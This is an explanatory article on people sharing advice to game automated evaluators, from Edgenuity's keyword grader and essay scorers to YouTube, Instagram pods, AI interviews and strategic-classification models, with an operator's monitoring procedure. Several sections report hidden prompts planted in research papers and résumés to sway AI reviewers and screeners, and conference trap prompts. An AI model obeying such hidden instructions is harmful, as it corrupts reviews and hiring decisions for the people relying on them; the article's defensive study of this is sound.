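# When the people being evaluated coach each other to satisfy an AI evaluator

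## What coaching for an AI evaluator is

Coaching for an AI evaluator is giving or selling advice on how to raise the scores it assigns, whether or not the advice is correct. Schools, employers, testing companies and online marketplaces now use software to score much of what people send them, including essays, job applications and product listings. People share advice when these scores decide something they want. Some coaching teaches the skill being tested, but some raises the score without improving the skill, and it can be hard to tell which happened from the score alone.

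At the start of the 2020 school year Lazare Simmons, a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles, was taking history on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. His first short written assignment earned 50 out of 100. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the mark arrived less than a second after he submitted the work, which made his mother, Dana Simmons, realise that software had graded it. Over the next few days she compared his answers with the correct ones shown after each assignment and concluded that the software was searching for particular words. Lazare began writing two full sentences followed by a string of loosely relevant words, which he usually found in the article or video behind the question. He got full marks every time. His mother, a historian at the University of California, shared the method on Twitter with other pupils on the platform.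 The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes her post, which said her son had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing".

Other pupils had already worked this out. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* reproduces interviews from The Verge, the technology site that broke the story. One pupil at another school had copied the question into the answer box throughout the previous semester and received full credit "pretty much every time". Another submitted batches of related words, but only when "completely clueless", and this worked "more often than not".

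Edgenuity explained the scoring on its own website, so pupils could exploit it without breaking into anything. For some questions, an answer with none of the keywords earned 0% and an answer with at least one earned 100%. For others, the percentage depended on the number of keywords. Teachers could override the marks, and the company said in its defence that the software only gave them "scoring guidance", in a statement reprinted in Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020), a post on an education blog. Pupils doubted that their teachers looked. Short answers were only a small portion of the coursework, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, so the trick alone was not enough to pass a whole course.

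A keyword is a reasonable sign of understanding as long as pupils aren't deliberately trying to include it. A pupil who knows why Constantinople grew rich will probably mention trade, and one who doesn't may well leave it out. Essay scorers generally rely on such signs. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describe the scorers' features as approximations of what human graders consider. Edgenuity's grader could be wrong in both directions, since a pupil could use the keyword without understanding anything, or understand the lesson and use a synonym. That grader was crude, but better systems of the time could also be fooled. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, randomly shuffled the words of real short answers, and in the worst case a scorer accepted up to 60% of the results.

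### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | On Edgenuity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The automated system that scores, ranks or accepts submissions, and by extension the organisation that runs it | The short-answer grader, and the company and schools behind it |
| Evaluated party | A person or firm whose submission the evaluator scores | Lazare Simmons |
| Construct | The quality that the score should measure | Understanding of the history lesson |
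| Exploit | A way of raising the score without raising the construct | The string of keywords |
| Gaming | Using an exploit, whether or not the user thinks of it as cheating | Submitting the string |
| Improvement | A change that raises both the score and the construct | Studying the lesson again and answering better |
| Coaching | Passing on advice about how to raise the score, right or wrong | Dana Simmons's post |

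Gaming, in this sense, does not imply wrongdoing. A commenter on *Hacking AI-Graded Tests* (2020), a post on the computer-security blog Schneier on Security, argued that a pupil who fits an answer to the grading system is not cheating, and that if anyone cheated, it was the grader. The operator of an evaluator does not have to settle that argument, because the scores have lost their meaning either way.

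The difference between gaming and improvement is causal, and formal models of gaming build on this. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) frames the difference as a counterfactual about whether changing a person's features would have changed their true quality or only the prediction. The person's motive is irrelevant. In an example from the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a student who studies harder purely to clear a school's admission threshold is acting strategically and also becomes a better candidate. In practice, an evaluator can distinguish the two by measuring the same construct in a second way that the coach did not have in mind. If a teacher had asked Lazare to explain Constantinople's wealth aloud, the keyword strings would not have helped him.

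A trial in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo is an example of honest preparation with a machine. In 2019 researchers randomly divided 178 public schools into three groups. Pupils in 110 of the schools wrote five practice essays on a platform whose software immediately gave feedback and an estimated score, and in half of those schools human graders added marks and comments. The pupils then sat the national university entrance exam, where official graders marked their essays. J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil* reports that both groups outscored the comparison schools by about 0.09 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students' writing skills* puts this at 17 points out of 1,000.

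That is a small gain next to a jump from 50 to 100, and it is not conclusive evidence of better writing, because people can teach to a human-marked exam too. Marks for a policy proposal rose most, by 0.14 to 0.16 standard deviations, but this may be one of the easier parts to drill. Marks for analysis rose by 0.06 in the software-only schools and did not change in the others. Still, the pupils had practised with one judge and did better with another, which can't be said of the keyword strings.

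Learning the format of a test, or how to divide the time, doesn't fit neatly into these definitions. It raises the score without adding to the construct, but it mostly helps people whose scores were too low, so it makes their scores more accurate. Testing organisations generally encourage this kind of preparation, and for practical purposes it counts as improvement.

### The testing field's older term

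Before large language models arrived, test developers already called exploits "construct-irrelevant response strategies". *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues, 2013) applied the term to "shell language", stock sentences that sound like argument but never engage with the question. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term to define gaming a test as using such strategies in a way that hides the test taker's true ability.

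Whether something is "irrelevant" depends on what the test is for. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied a test that asks students how they would handle a difficult situation at work or in a group project. It should measure skills like teamwork and critical thinking, so its developers treated spelling and elegant prose as irrelevant. Advice to fix one's spelling would lead to real improvement on an English test, but here it would have no bearing on the skills being measured. It would also have little effect on the score, since random errors in up to about 30% of the characters hardly changed the marks.

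Bejar (2017), in *Threats to Score Meaning in Automated Scoring*, identifies two points at which irrelevant factors can affect a score. The software first converts a response into measurable features, such as word length or grammatical errors, and then combines them using a formula, which developers often fit to marks from human graders. A test taker can inflate a feature directly, or the human graders may have overvalued something like shell language, in which case the formula overvalues it too. Edgenuity's weakness was an extreme case of the first kind, because keywords had to stand in for the entire construct. Bejar calls the absence of a needed feature a design defect, which lasts until somebody redesigns the scorer.

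The older term suits exams better than it suits a product listing, which is not a response to anything. "Exploit" covers both.

### Good advice, exploits, bad advice and plain cheating

Coaching can improve the person, as the Brazilian practice essays do, or game the score, as the keyword string does. Much coaching does neither, because the advice is wrong.

Impressive vocabulary does not reliably fool essay software, although many people believe it does. Bejar describes a simulation on essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, in which researchers replaced 5% of the words with longer and rarer ones. Most scores did not change. Weak essays had a 10 to 15% chance of gaining a point or more on the six-point scale, while strong essays had an almost 30% chance of losing one. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025)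 tested a newer scorer and found that adding words typical of high-scoring essays lowered the average mark slightly, by 0.09 points.

A tip can also work on one evaluator and fail on another. Ravindran and Choi raised scores by an average of 0.93 points out of six by repeating the whole essay. When Walsh and Ivan tried repetition on a scorer built on GPT-5 models, the average fell from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. Copying the question earned full credit on Edgenuity, but the Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring FAQs* warn teachers who recommend it that a response made up largely of copied text can score zero. The FAQs add that, as a rule, at least 30% of a response must be the pupil's own writing. An operator who finds a tip in circulation therefore needs to test it on the current scorer before calling it an exploit.

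Coaching is different from impersonation and stealing questions. Darrow (2015), in *Cheater, cheater, MOOC beater*, reported on research at MIT and Harvard into students on the edX course platform who logged in under a second identity, collected the right answers, and then took the test as themselves. The scorer works properly in such a case, since the answers are correct and the problem is how the student got them. Identity checks and fresh questions address that problem, but they do little against a pupil who answers an unseen question in person and has learned what the software counts.

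### Why a crowd differs from one attacker

People who test a scorer's security tend to imagine one clever attacker or recruit a few. Cahill and colleagues describe an early study in which researchers invited experts to write essays that would trick e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's scoring software. Repeating paragraphs worked at the time. Such a study shows what is possible, but not how many people will do it, which may be very few. For example, the Babel generator is a program that writes grammatical nonsense full of rare words to fool essay scorers. When Cahill and colleagues ran a detector for such essays over 434,656 real submissions, it flagged 76, and human graders had already given those the lowest mark or none. Hardly anyone can write like Babel in an exam room, whereas simpler advice, such as adding keywords, is easy for anyone to remember.

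People who talk to each other also pool the results of their attempts. Bejar took some comfort in thinking that finding the best strategy against an essay scorer would require a large stock of essays and access to the scorer. Thousands of pupils who submit work every week and compare their marks together have both, and each attempt takes almost no extra effort because they had to hand in something anyway. A public thread, SmartCustomer's *How does it automatically grade the short answer questions?* (2019), shows the process on a small scale. Somebody asked the question about Edgenuity in June 2019. In April 2020, some four months before the Simmons family worked it out, a stranger answered that it looked for keywords. Further answers arrived until 2022, and they conflict. One says that newer versions also check length, another that the grader wants one specific answer, and a teacher recommends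 three to five solid sentences. A pupil with homework due could try several of these suggestions in an evening.

Coaching also lets people reuse a method they could not have found themselves. Dana Simmons needed patience and some feel for software to infer the rule, and she told The Verge that her son had an A+ "because his parents have graduate degrees" and an interest in technology. Once she had posted the method, a pupil could use it without such parents or any idea why it worked. The same is true of the memorised templates that circulate among people taking English tests. These later users matter more to the operator than the discoverer does, because one gamed score is an error in one record, while ten thousand change what a high score means for everybody, including the people who earned theirs.

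All this depends on many people being scored by the same system. Human graders differ, and a trick that pleases one teacher may annoy another. Edgenuity had customers in more than 20,000 schools, including 20 of the 25 largest US districts, so a trick discovered in one school was likely to work in the others. Different tests may also share a scoring engine. Bejar points out that an engine is expensive to build and that its owner needs several tests, each with its own scoring model, to justify the investment. The weights may differ from test to test, but where the underlying features are the same, an exploit aimed at one test has a fair chance of working on another.

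It is less clear how well exploits for one maker's scorer work on another's, and the opposite results for repeated text are a reason for caution. But Walsh and Ivan's scorer runs on a commercial language model that other organisations can also rent. Evaluators built on the same model may share some of its weaknesses, even if their operators use different scoring products.

### Precision, recall and base rate

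When an operator uses a detector to flag gamed submissions, three quantities determine how far to trust the flags. Precision is the share of flagged submissions that are gamed. Recall is the share of gamed submissions that the detector flags. The base rate is the share of all submissions that are gamed.

Samant and colleagues, working on the Pearson Test of English, tested a detector for memorised text on 106 essays, 55 of which human raters had marked as heavily templated. The detector flagged 32 essays, all of them among the 55, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 58.2%. The researchers deliberately favoured precision because a false flag can lower an honest test taker's score.

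About half the essays in that sample were gamed, which makes any detector look more precise than it would be where gaming is rare. Suppose this one also wrongly flags 1% of honest essays. A trial with only 51 honest essays would wrongly flag none of them about six times in ten. Among 10,000 submissions, half of them gamed, the detector would catch about 2,900 gamed essays and wrongly flag 50 honest ones, for a precision of 98%. If only 1% were gamed, the same detector would catch 58 and wrongly flag 99, so nearly two in three flagged essays would be honest.

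Recall is also limited, because it covers only the gaming that somebody has recognised. Samant and colleagues observe that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they see it, and recognise it as a template only after seeing nearly identical wording several times. A detector can therefore have excellent recall on last year's exploits even if it misses new ones that nobody has counted yet.

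## How exploits are found and passed on

People who find a new exploit usually talk about it, so an operator who follows those conversations can learn of it before any detector catches it. With most exploits in circulation, somebody discovered a weakness, friends tried it and compared results, and people then simplified the finding into an easily remembered rule and shared it through classrooms, forums, short videos and group chats. False advice can spread the same way, so much of what an operator hears will be wrong.

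### Discovery by trial, by reading and by leak

Experimenting takes little effort when an evaluator answers at once and allows another attempt. In 2001 the school district in Irvine, California, signed up for Criterion, an essay-grading program from the Educational Testing Service. It scored essays within seconds, and pupils could revise their work as often as they wanted. Manzo's *Essay Grading Goes Digital*, published in Education Week in May 2003, reports that seventh graders in Pat Thornton's English classes soon noticed that certain predictable words, phrases and features earned a good grade however poor the essay was. They called this "schmoozing", and one of them explained it to Thornton, who still read their work and thought she was harder to fool.

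Once a class has a word for a trick, students can pass it on in a sentence. Knowing the word also helps an operator, because a search for "cheating" would have missed "schmoozing".

Criterion was a practice tool, so little depended on its grades. But the Educational Testing Service also used its scoring software for essays on the Graduate Management Admission Test, which business schools use to select students. A practice tool with unlimited attempts lets people experiment on software that may later score them in an exam, where each attempt costs money and counts.

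Some people don't need to experiment because they can read the rule, as Edgenuity's pupils could on the company's website. Other people's submissions can be just as informative. Philosophy News' *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, reposted from the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes how this works on arXiv, an online repository for research papers. Authors there often upload a paper's source file along with the paper, and anyone can download the source file, including earlier versions. Some authors put hidden text in their papers, which software reads but human readers don't see, and later deleted it, but anyone could still find it in the earlier versions.

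Secrets also leak, especially when thousands of people handle the documents. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, forbids its reviewers to upload papers to AI chatbots. In 2026 the organisers enforced this by hiding an instruction in the papers that told chatbots to include telltale phrases in any review they wrote. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the instruction because he sometimes converts papers to Word files, which reveals some hidden text. He assumed that the authors were cheating and at first rejected the paper. Then he found hidden text in a second paper and saw researchers discussing it on Reddit. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same text in all four of her papers. The organisers told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the details without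 making the trap less effective, but reviewers who had read the Reddit thread already knew about the hidden text.

### Testing on friends' results

A person with one good result can't tell whether a trick worked or they were just lucky, so people compare results. Bishop (2019), in *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, studied how British beauty vloggers do this. Their evaluator is YouTube's recommendation system, which determines who sees a video and so how much its maker earns. Bishop interviewed ten vloggers and nine people who worked around them, such as talent agents, and followed more than 30 vloggers online between 2015 and 2018. The vloggers exchange what she calls "algorithmic gossip", meaning theories and strategies about recommender algorithms that people build and share together to stay visible.

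One vlogger, Astrid, told Bishop that YouTubers ask each other in message groups whether they are "having a terrible week too". If everyone is, YouTube has probably changed something. If nobody else is, the problem is more likely to be with the vlogger's own channel.

Some vloggers collected data from their fans. Around the start of 2018, many creators suspected that YouTube had begun to filter the inbox where subscribers used to see every new video. Carly Rowena ran a poll on Instagram asking followers whether her latest video had appeared in their inboxes. Rachel Levin asked fans for pictures of their inboxes and received 41 images, many of them irrelevant. YouTube never officially confirmed the change, but Bishop thinks those pictures include evidence of it.

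This is a reasonable way to find out whether something changed, but it doesn't reliably show why, because friends tend to run similar channels and rarely change only one thing at a time. Bishop's interviewees seemed aware of this, and often began a theory with "I feel like" or "in my opinion".

An operator will see little of how exploits are found and passed on. Full-time vloggers had their own Facebook group, and even a group for small London channels asked newcomers to prove that they lived locally and posted regularly. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit, compiled members' observations into a log of platform changes, but membership cost between $75 and $500 a year, and several vloggers told Bishop they couldn't afford it.

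### From a finding to a rule of thumb

Advice loses detail as people pass it on. In 2016 the vlogger Sophie Eggleton worried on Twitter that she was putting quantity before quality. Another vlogger, Zoe London, reassured her that there was "something in the YouTube playbook" about the algorithm rewarding 15 minutes of content a week. The remark could be useful without either of them looking it up. It reached both women's followers as a number with an official-sounding source, but without any indication of whether the playbook contained such a rule or what kind of channel it applied to.

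The belief that YouTube favoured beauty videos had a larger effect. Melanie, a popular vlogger, told Bishop that she took up beauty because she had heard such videos did well. Astrid, who mostly talks about books, made an occasional video in the beauty style because it drew about five times her usual views. But beauty videos may get more views because more people want to watch them, not because YouTube favours them, in which case the algorithm is working as YouTube intended.

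Teachers deliberately shorten their advice so that a class can remember it. The World Economic Forum's *In South Korea, you can take a class* (2020), a republished Reuters report, describes lessons in Seoul for job seekers facing automated interviews. At the time, nearly a quarter of the country's top 131 companies used AI in hiring or planned to. One video system that Reuters reviewed counted expressions such as fear and joy and analysed the candidate's choice of words. Park Seong-jung, a careers consultant whose firm offered three hours of training for up to 100,000 won (about $86), told one class which part of the face to smile with. This may have helped with some systems, but other employers used games to judge candidates, and a manager at Midas IT, a software firm, told Reuters that some games had no right answer. A student who remembers only the rule about smiling can't tell where it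 applies.

### Circulation

Instagram engagement pods are the best-measured example of a widely shared exploit, although the main study is now several years old. A pod is a group whose members like and comment on each other's posts so that Instagram's ranking algorithm treats the posts as popular and shows them to more people. For *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) first searched Google as a newcomer looking for a pod would, and found blog posts, forums and curated lists of pods. Most of the pods ran on the messaging app Telegram. The researchers then collected 1.8 million Instagram posts that 111,455 users had advertised in 432 pods.

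A user who wanted attention for a post first had to interact with other members' posts as much as the pod's rules required, and bots often removed those who didn't. Anyone could learn the method from the rules. Only 4% of pods required a minimum number of followers, according to MediaPost's *Pod People Are Gaming Instagram Engagement Rates*, and pods advertised on each other's message boards. Half of the pods had 156 members or fewer, but the 25 largest accounted for 54% of the posts, so an operator could have seen most of the activity by watching only those 25.

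To measure whether pods worked, Weerasinghe and colleagues compared the comments on users' posts before and after they first used a pod, leaving out later posts that seemed to come from pods themselves. Comments at least doubled for 70% of users, and the average rise among them was fivefold. These figures probably overstate the pods' effect. The researchers could not assign people to pods at random, and people who join pods are likely to be promoting their accounts in other ways too. The classifier that separated pod posts from ordinary ones also missed about 13% of pod posts, so some pod comments will have been counted as genuine interest. *Influencer Cartels* (2024) shows that pods outlasted the study, with screenshots of one operating on Telegram in March 2024.

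Academic researchers shared an exploit with much less evidence that it worked. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for telltale phrases on 7 July 2025 and found 18 manuscripts with hidden text telling AI reviewers to be favourable. Nikkei Asia had already found 17, mostly in computer science, by authors from 14 universities in eight countries, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*. Lin regards the total as a lower bound, since careful authors would have removed the text before posting their papers publicly.

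The 18 manuscripts contained only six versions of the hidden text. Seven manuscripts used identical wording, and one version combined two others. Lin infers from this that authors copied from each other. The inference is weakened by the fact that a search for known phrases is bound to find papers that share them. However, one author, interviewed anonymously for the article on Philosophy News, said the idea came from a post on X. This author believed that an AI-written review had led to the rejection of an earlier paper, and added the hidden text without consulting the co-authors. The author realised there was a problem only after a conference rejected the new paper for misconduct.

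These authors could hardly have known whether the instructions helped them, because they couldn't see which reviewers used AI. When Lin tried such instructions on a chatbot, they had no effect if the request explicitly asked for criticism. Research that Lin cites found that injected text could raise an AI reviewer's average score from 5.34 to 7.99.

Conferences reacted quickly. In July 2025 the organisers of ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* calling hidden requests for a good review scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were not supposed to use AI. They compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. They had found a handful of cases among accepted papers, but let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away, and reported the authors to the conference's board. The next year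 they hid text of their own to catch reviewers who broke the rules on AI use, the same trap that later leaked at NeurIPS. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 506 reviewers at ICML. The conference rejected the 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

Job seekers' advice travels further, because nearly everyone applies for a job at some point and newspapers like the story. In August 2026, MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), a reposted recruiter's column, discussed a viral X post about hiding text in a résumé. On the same day, the American magazine Black Enterprise published Michelle's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026). By September the story had reached Hindi readers through the business news site Moneycontrol Hindi (2026). Such reporting can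 make a rumour look like an established fact. In June the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал had told readers in *Шанси на співбесіду стають вищими* (2026) that young people had found a way past automatic résumé checks, and that it significantly raised their chances of an interview.

### Beliefs that nobody has tested

People also adjust to an evaluator without any advice, because they have their own beliefs about what it rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants on how people behave when they think an AI is judging them. The researchers suspected that people expect an AI to value analytical ability over intuition and present themselves to match.

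In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told a random half that an AI would assess how they approached a task and told the rest that a person would, but said nothing about the task itself. People who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than people who expected a person. They were also much more convinced that the assessment would favor analytical qualities, although nobody had told them so.

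Another experiment included people who described themselves with no mention of assessment. They averaged 5.42 for analytical approach, compared with 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer who wanted candidates above 6, and found that 27% of participants would have been chosen under AI assessment but not under human assessment. This hypothetical cut-off is close to the averages, where a small shift carries many people across, but many real cut-offs also fall where scores are concentrated.

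The effect also appeared when something was at stake. In one study, 1,789 people competed for places in a paid-research pool by ranking eight attributes, four of them analytical, by how well they described them. The median sum of the four analytical ranks was 16 for people facing an algorithm and 18 for people facing a person. A lower sum is more analytical, and the minimum is 10. On the freelancing site Upwork, 278 applicants for an event-planning job showed a similar difference (4.41 against 4.02 out of seven), though the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. The weakest evidence comes from 1,421 real applicants who had taken game-based hiring tests. Those who suspected an algorithm was more involved reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

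Two of the experiments changed what participants believed about the algorithm. Goergen and colleagues asked some participants, before the ranking task, to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. Their median was 20, the same as for people facing a human, compared with 18 for others facing the algorithm. In a follow-up, participants who had to explain why an algorithm might be able to consider emotions and intuition presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human.

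All the differences are modest, and the studies measured self-descriptions, which are easier to change than essays. But the participants shifted theirs in the same direction without a coach or any information about the scorer. An operator can't dismiss a rumour just because it is false. If thousands of applicants believe that a hiring system penalises warmth, it will receive thousands of colder applications, and the errors won't cancel out because they all lean the same way.

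### Why false advice survives

One person's experience is too noisy to reliably correct a false belief. Suppose 1,000 job seekers each send 20 applications, adopt a tip that does nothing, and send 20 more, and every application has a one in ten chance of leading to an interview. By luck alone, about 390 of them will get more interviews after adopting the tip than before. If half of those 390 post that the tip worked, and one in twenty of the others post that it didn't, readers will see about 195 recommendations and 30 complaints.

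The numbers are invented, but real examples of the imbalance are easy to find. Park, the consultant in Seoul, monitored a chat room with more than 600 participants, where many messages thanked him for the classes and reported success in AI interviews. It is impossible to tell from the messages how many of his other students failed. People who fail may also leave the chat room, since those who give up looking for a job have little reason to stay. Kim Seok-wu, a 22-year-old student in the same Reuters report who had not taken lessons, was rejected after an AI interview and decided to go to graduate school instead of looking for a job.

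Sellers choose the evidence they show. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on Telegram, examined 68 that offered fake likes, followers and comments, and found that 39 posted pictures as proof of successful orders. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) describes self-styled experts who make a career of selling theories about YouTube's algorithm.

The quality of advice should also depend on how much feedback people get. Thornton's pupils saw a score within seconds, so a useless trick would not have lasted long in her class. Job applicants mostly get no feedback. Past the Bots' *2 in 3 Job Seekers Claim They've Been Rejected by AI* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells résumé checks, points out that applicants rarely learn whether the problem was formatting, missing keywords or competition from 400 other candidates. It cites a survey by the job-search firm Huntr in which 66%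 of job seekers believed that AI had rejected them at least once, and 42% were willing to use AI to exaggerate or misrepresent parts of their résumé if it would get them an interview.

Communities sometimes correct themselves. *Algorithmic Anthropomorphizing, Platform Gossip, and Backlashes* analysed 144 posts about YouTube's algorithm on r/NewTubers, a Reddit forum for new creators. Some members passed on myths and gossip, while others tried to demystify the algorithm or pushed back against the talk about it. An operator who reads only the original post will miss any replies that correct it.

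### A monitoring procedure

One person can do most of the monitoring in a few hours a week. The intervals below are a matter of judgement, and an evaluator with high stakes or frequent updates needs shorter ones.

| Where to look | What to collect | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Public forums, short videos and search results | New claims, the slang people use for them, and the replies | Weekly, and daily for a week after a scorer update or major test date |
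| Evaluated parties | The advice they followed and where they heard it, in a voluntary survey after the decision | Every round |
| Teachers, recruiters and others who read submissions | Anything odd or repeated | As it comes in, with a monthly review |
| Publicly posted submissions | Known hidden text and close copies of it | Monthly |
| The operator's own help pages | Sentences that reveal the rule, and popular misquotations of them | At every revision |

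The search should start with the questions a newcomer would type, as Weerasinghe and colleagues' search did. The list of places to search needs regular updates, because half of the pods in their study lasted less than 0.87 years. Closed groups are harder to search. Staff who join under false names invade people's privacy and will damage trust if anyone finds out, so it is better to survey members about what they have heard. The operator has to promise that answers won't affect anyone's score, and keep that promise.

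For each claim, the log should record the date, the place, the kind of change, the promised effect and the evaluator it supposedly works on. It should also separate independent reports from repeats, since fifty posts may all go back to one. The log should include complaints too, because a claim that the scorer treats some group unfairly may be false, but it may also be the first report of a real fault. Access should be limited, because people could use a complete log to learn how to game the evaluator. Finding out how many people use an exploit, rather than just talk about it, requires searching the submissions themselves, as in the count of hidden text in about 200,000 résumés.

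A claim that people repeat often, or that promises a large effect, deserves a test on the current scorer:

1. Decide in advance how large a rise would matter.
2. Take about 200 past submissions from across the score range and make the claimed change to a copy of each. Make a second copy with an irrelevant change of the same length, in case any added text raises the score.
3. Score everything in a test environment, away from live decisions. If score changes typically vary by about half a point, 200 pairs will detect an average effect of a tenth of a point about four times in five.
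4. Count how many copies cross the pass mark, as well as the average change. A small average can hide a large effect near the cut-off.
5. Ask human judges who don't know which version is which to rate the originals and the changed copies for the construct. If their ratings rise along with the score, the tip is probably an improvement. If only the score rises, it is an exploit.

Testing advice about behaviour, such as how to smile in a video interview, requires volunteers, because nobody can reliably edit the behaviour into an old recording. The operator can give the advice to a random half and irrelevant advice to the rest. This takes more people, since each provides only one result. Goergen and colleagues calculated that they needed 506 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The result holds only for the version of the scorer tested,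 so the operator should retest popular claims whenever the scorer changes.

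## What an exploit is worth to one person

A test can show that an exploit works, but not who will use it. Someone who is going to pass anyway gains nothing from it, and someone far below the pass mark may not be able to use enough of it to pass. Strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects spend effort or money changing their features to get a better decision, can be used to calculate who gains and by how much. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) built the model that most of this work starts from. It begins with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might count books. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

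### The model

The evaluator moves first. It publishes a rule and commits to it, and each person then looks at the rule and decides what to submit. Four symbols describe that decision:

- x is what the person starts with, such as the score they would get honestly.
- x' is what they submit.
- f(x') is the evaluator's decision, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
- c(x, x') is the manipulation cost of getting from x to x', in money, effort or risk.

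The person chooses the x' that maximizes f(x') − c(x, x'), called their best response. Because a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the cost is measured as a fraction of what passing is worth to that person. Hardt and colleagues label a fail −1, which makes passing worth 2. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses 0 and 1, which keeps the arithmetic simpler.

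People therefore change something only if doing so turns a fail into a pass and takes no more than 1 unit of effort, and they change it only as much as the rule requires.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, with true abilities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that those at 70 or above are qualified. Faking raises a person's score without raising their ability, and costs 0.10 a point, so nobody will buy more than ten points. If the pass mark is 70, everyone from 60 up passes, including 100 people who are not qualified. (Someone at exactly 60 only breaks even, but can count as passing.)

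Now suppose a coach shows people how to fake for half the cost, 0.05 a point. They can then afford 20 points, and people from 50 up can pass. With the mark still at 70, the gains look like this:

| True ability | Points needed | Gain from faking, uncoached | Gain from faking, coached | What the coaching adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 69 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 65 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
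| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55 | 15 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 45 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exploit is worth most to people who nearly pass without it. Coaching, however, helps the person at 60 most, because without it their gain would only match the effort. It adds almost nothing for the person at 69, who could already gain the one point they need with little effort.

Most submissions have more than one feature to change. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that if raising a given feature by one unit always takes the same effort, people put all their effort into the feature that raises their score most per unit of effort. Suppose a scorer gives the quality of an argument twice the weight of an essay's length, but length takes a fifth as much effort to increase. Applicants will then write longer essays.

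### Judging a rule after people respond

On data from before anyone knew the rule, a pass mark of 70 makes no errors, while a mark of 80 fails the 100 qualified people between 70 and 80. Once people respond to the rule, 80 becomes the better mark. A mark of 70 now passes 100 unqualified people. With a mark of 80, every decision is correct, because everyone who started at 70 or above can reach it and nobody who started below 70 can. An evaluator that compares the two marks on the old data will choose the wrong one.

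For this reason Hardt and colleagues count an evaluator's errors after each person has made their best response, and compare its decisions with what people were like before they changed anything. They also give a method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change is the price of what the person wants to have minus the price of what they already have. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. In the example above, their method raises the honest mark of 70 by the ten points that people can afford to fake. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

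### Who pays for a higher mark

Raising the mark from 70 to 80 doesn't reduce the amount of faking. At either mark, 100 people fake, at an average cost of 0.50. At 70 they are unqualified, but at 80 they are the qualified people between 70 and 80, who have to fake to get what they deserve.

Milli and colleagues call this cost the social burden, defined as the lowest cost at which a qualified person can pass, averaged over all qualified people. In the example, 300 people are qualified. A mark of 70 costs them nothing, but a mark of 80 costs 100 of them an average of 0.50, so the social burden is about 0.17.

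Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off is general, provided that people need more resources to look more likely to be qualified. Any rule that is more accurate, once people respond, than the rule that would be best if nobody gamed it also increases the social burden. They argue that researchers had mostly considered either ignoring gaming or eliminating its errors however large the burden, but an evaluator can also choose a mark in between. At 75, for instance, 50 unqualified people pass, half as many as at 70, and the social burden is about 0.04, a quarter of what it is at 80. The exact figures depend on abilities being evenly spread. Above 80, the burden keeps rising and accuracy falls, because the evaluator starts to fail qualified people who don't have the resources to reach the mark.

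A mark of 80 also works only if qualified people fake, and some will refuse on principle or not know how. If only 30% of people fake, a mark of 70 passes 30 unqualified people, but a mark of 80 fails 70 qualified ones. If 80% fake, a mark of 70 passes 80 unqualified people and a mark of 80 fails 20 qualified ones. If abilities are evenly spread and both kinds of error matter equally, raising the mark reduces errors only when more than half of the people near it fake. An operator should estimate how common an exploit is before raising the mark to counter it.

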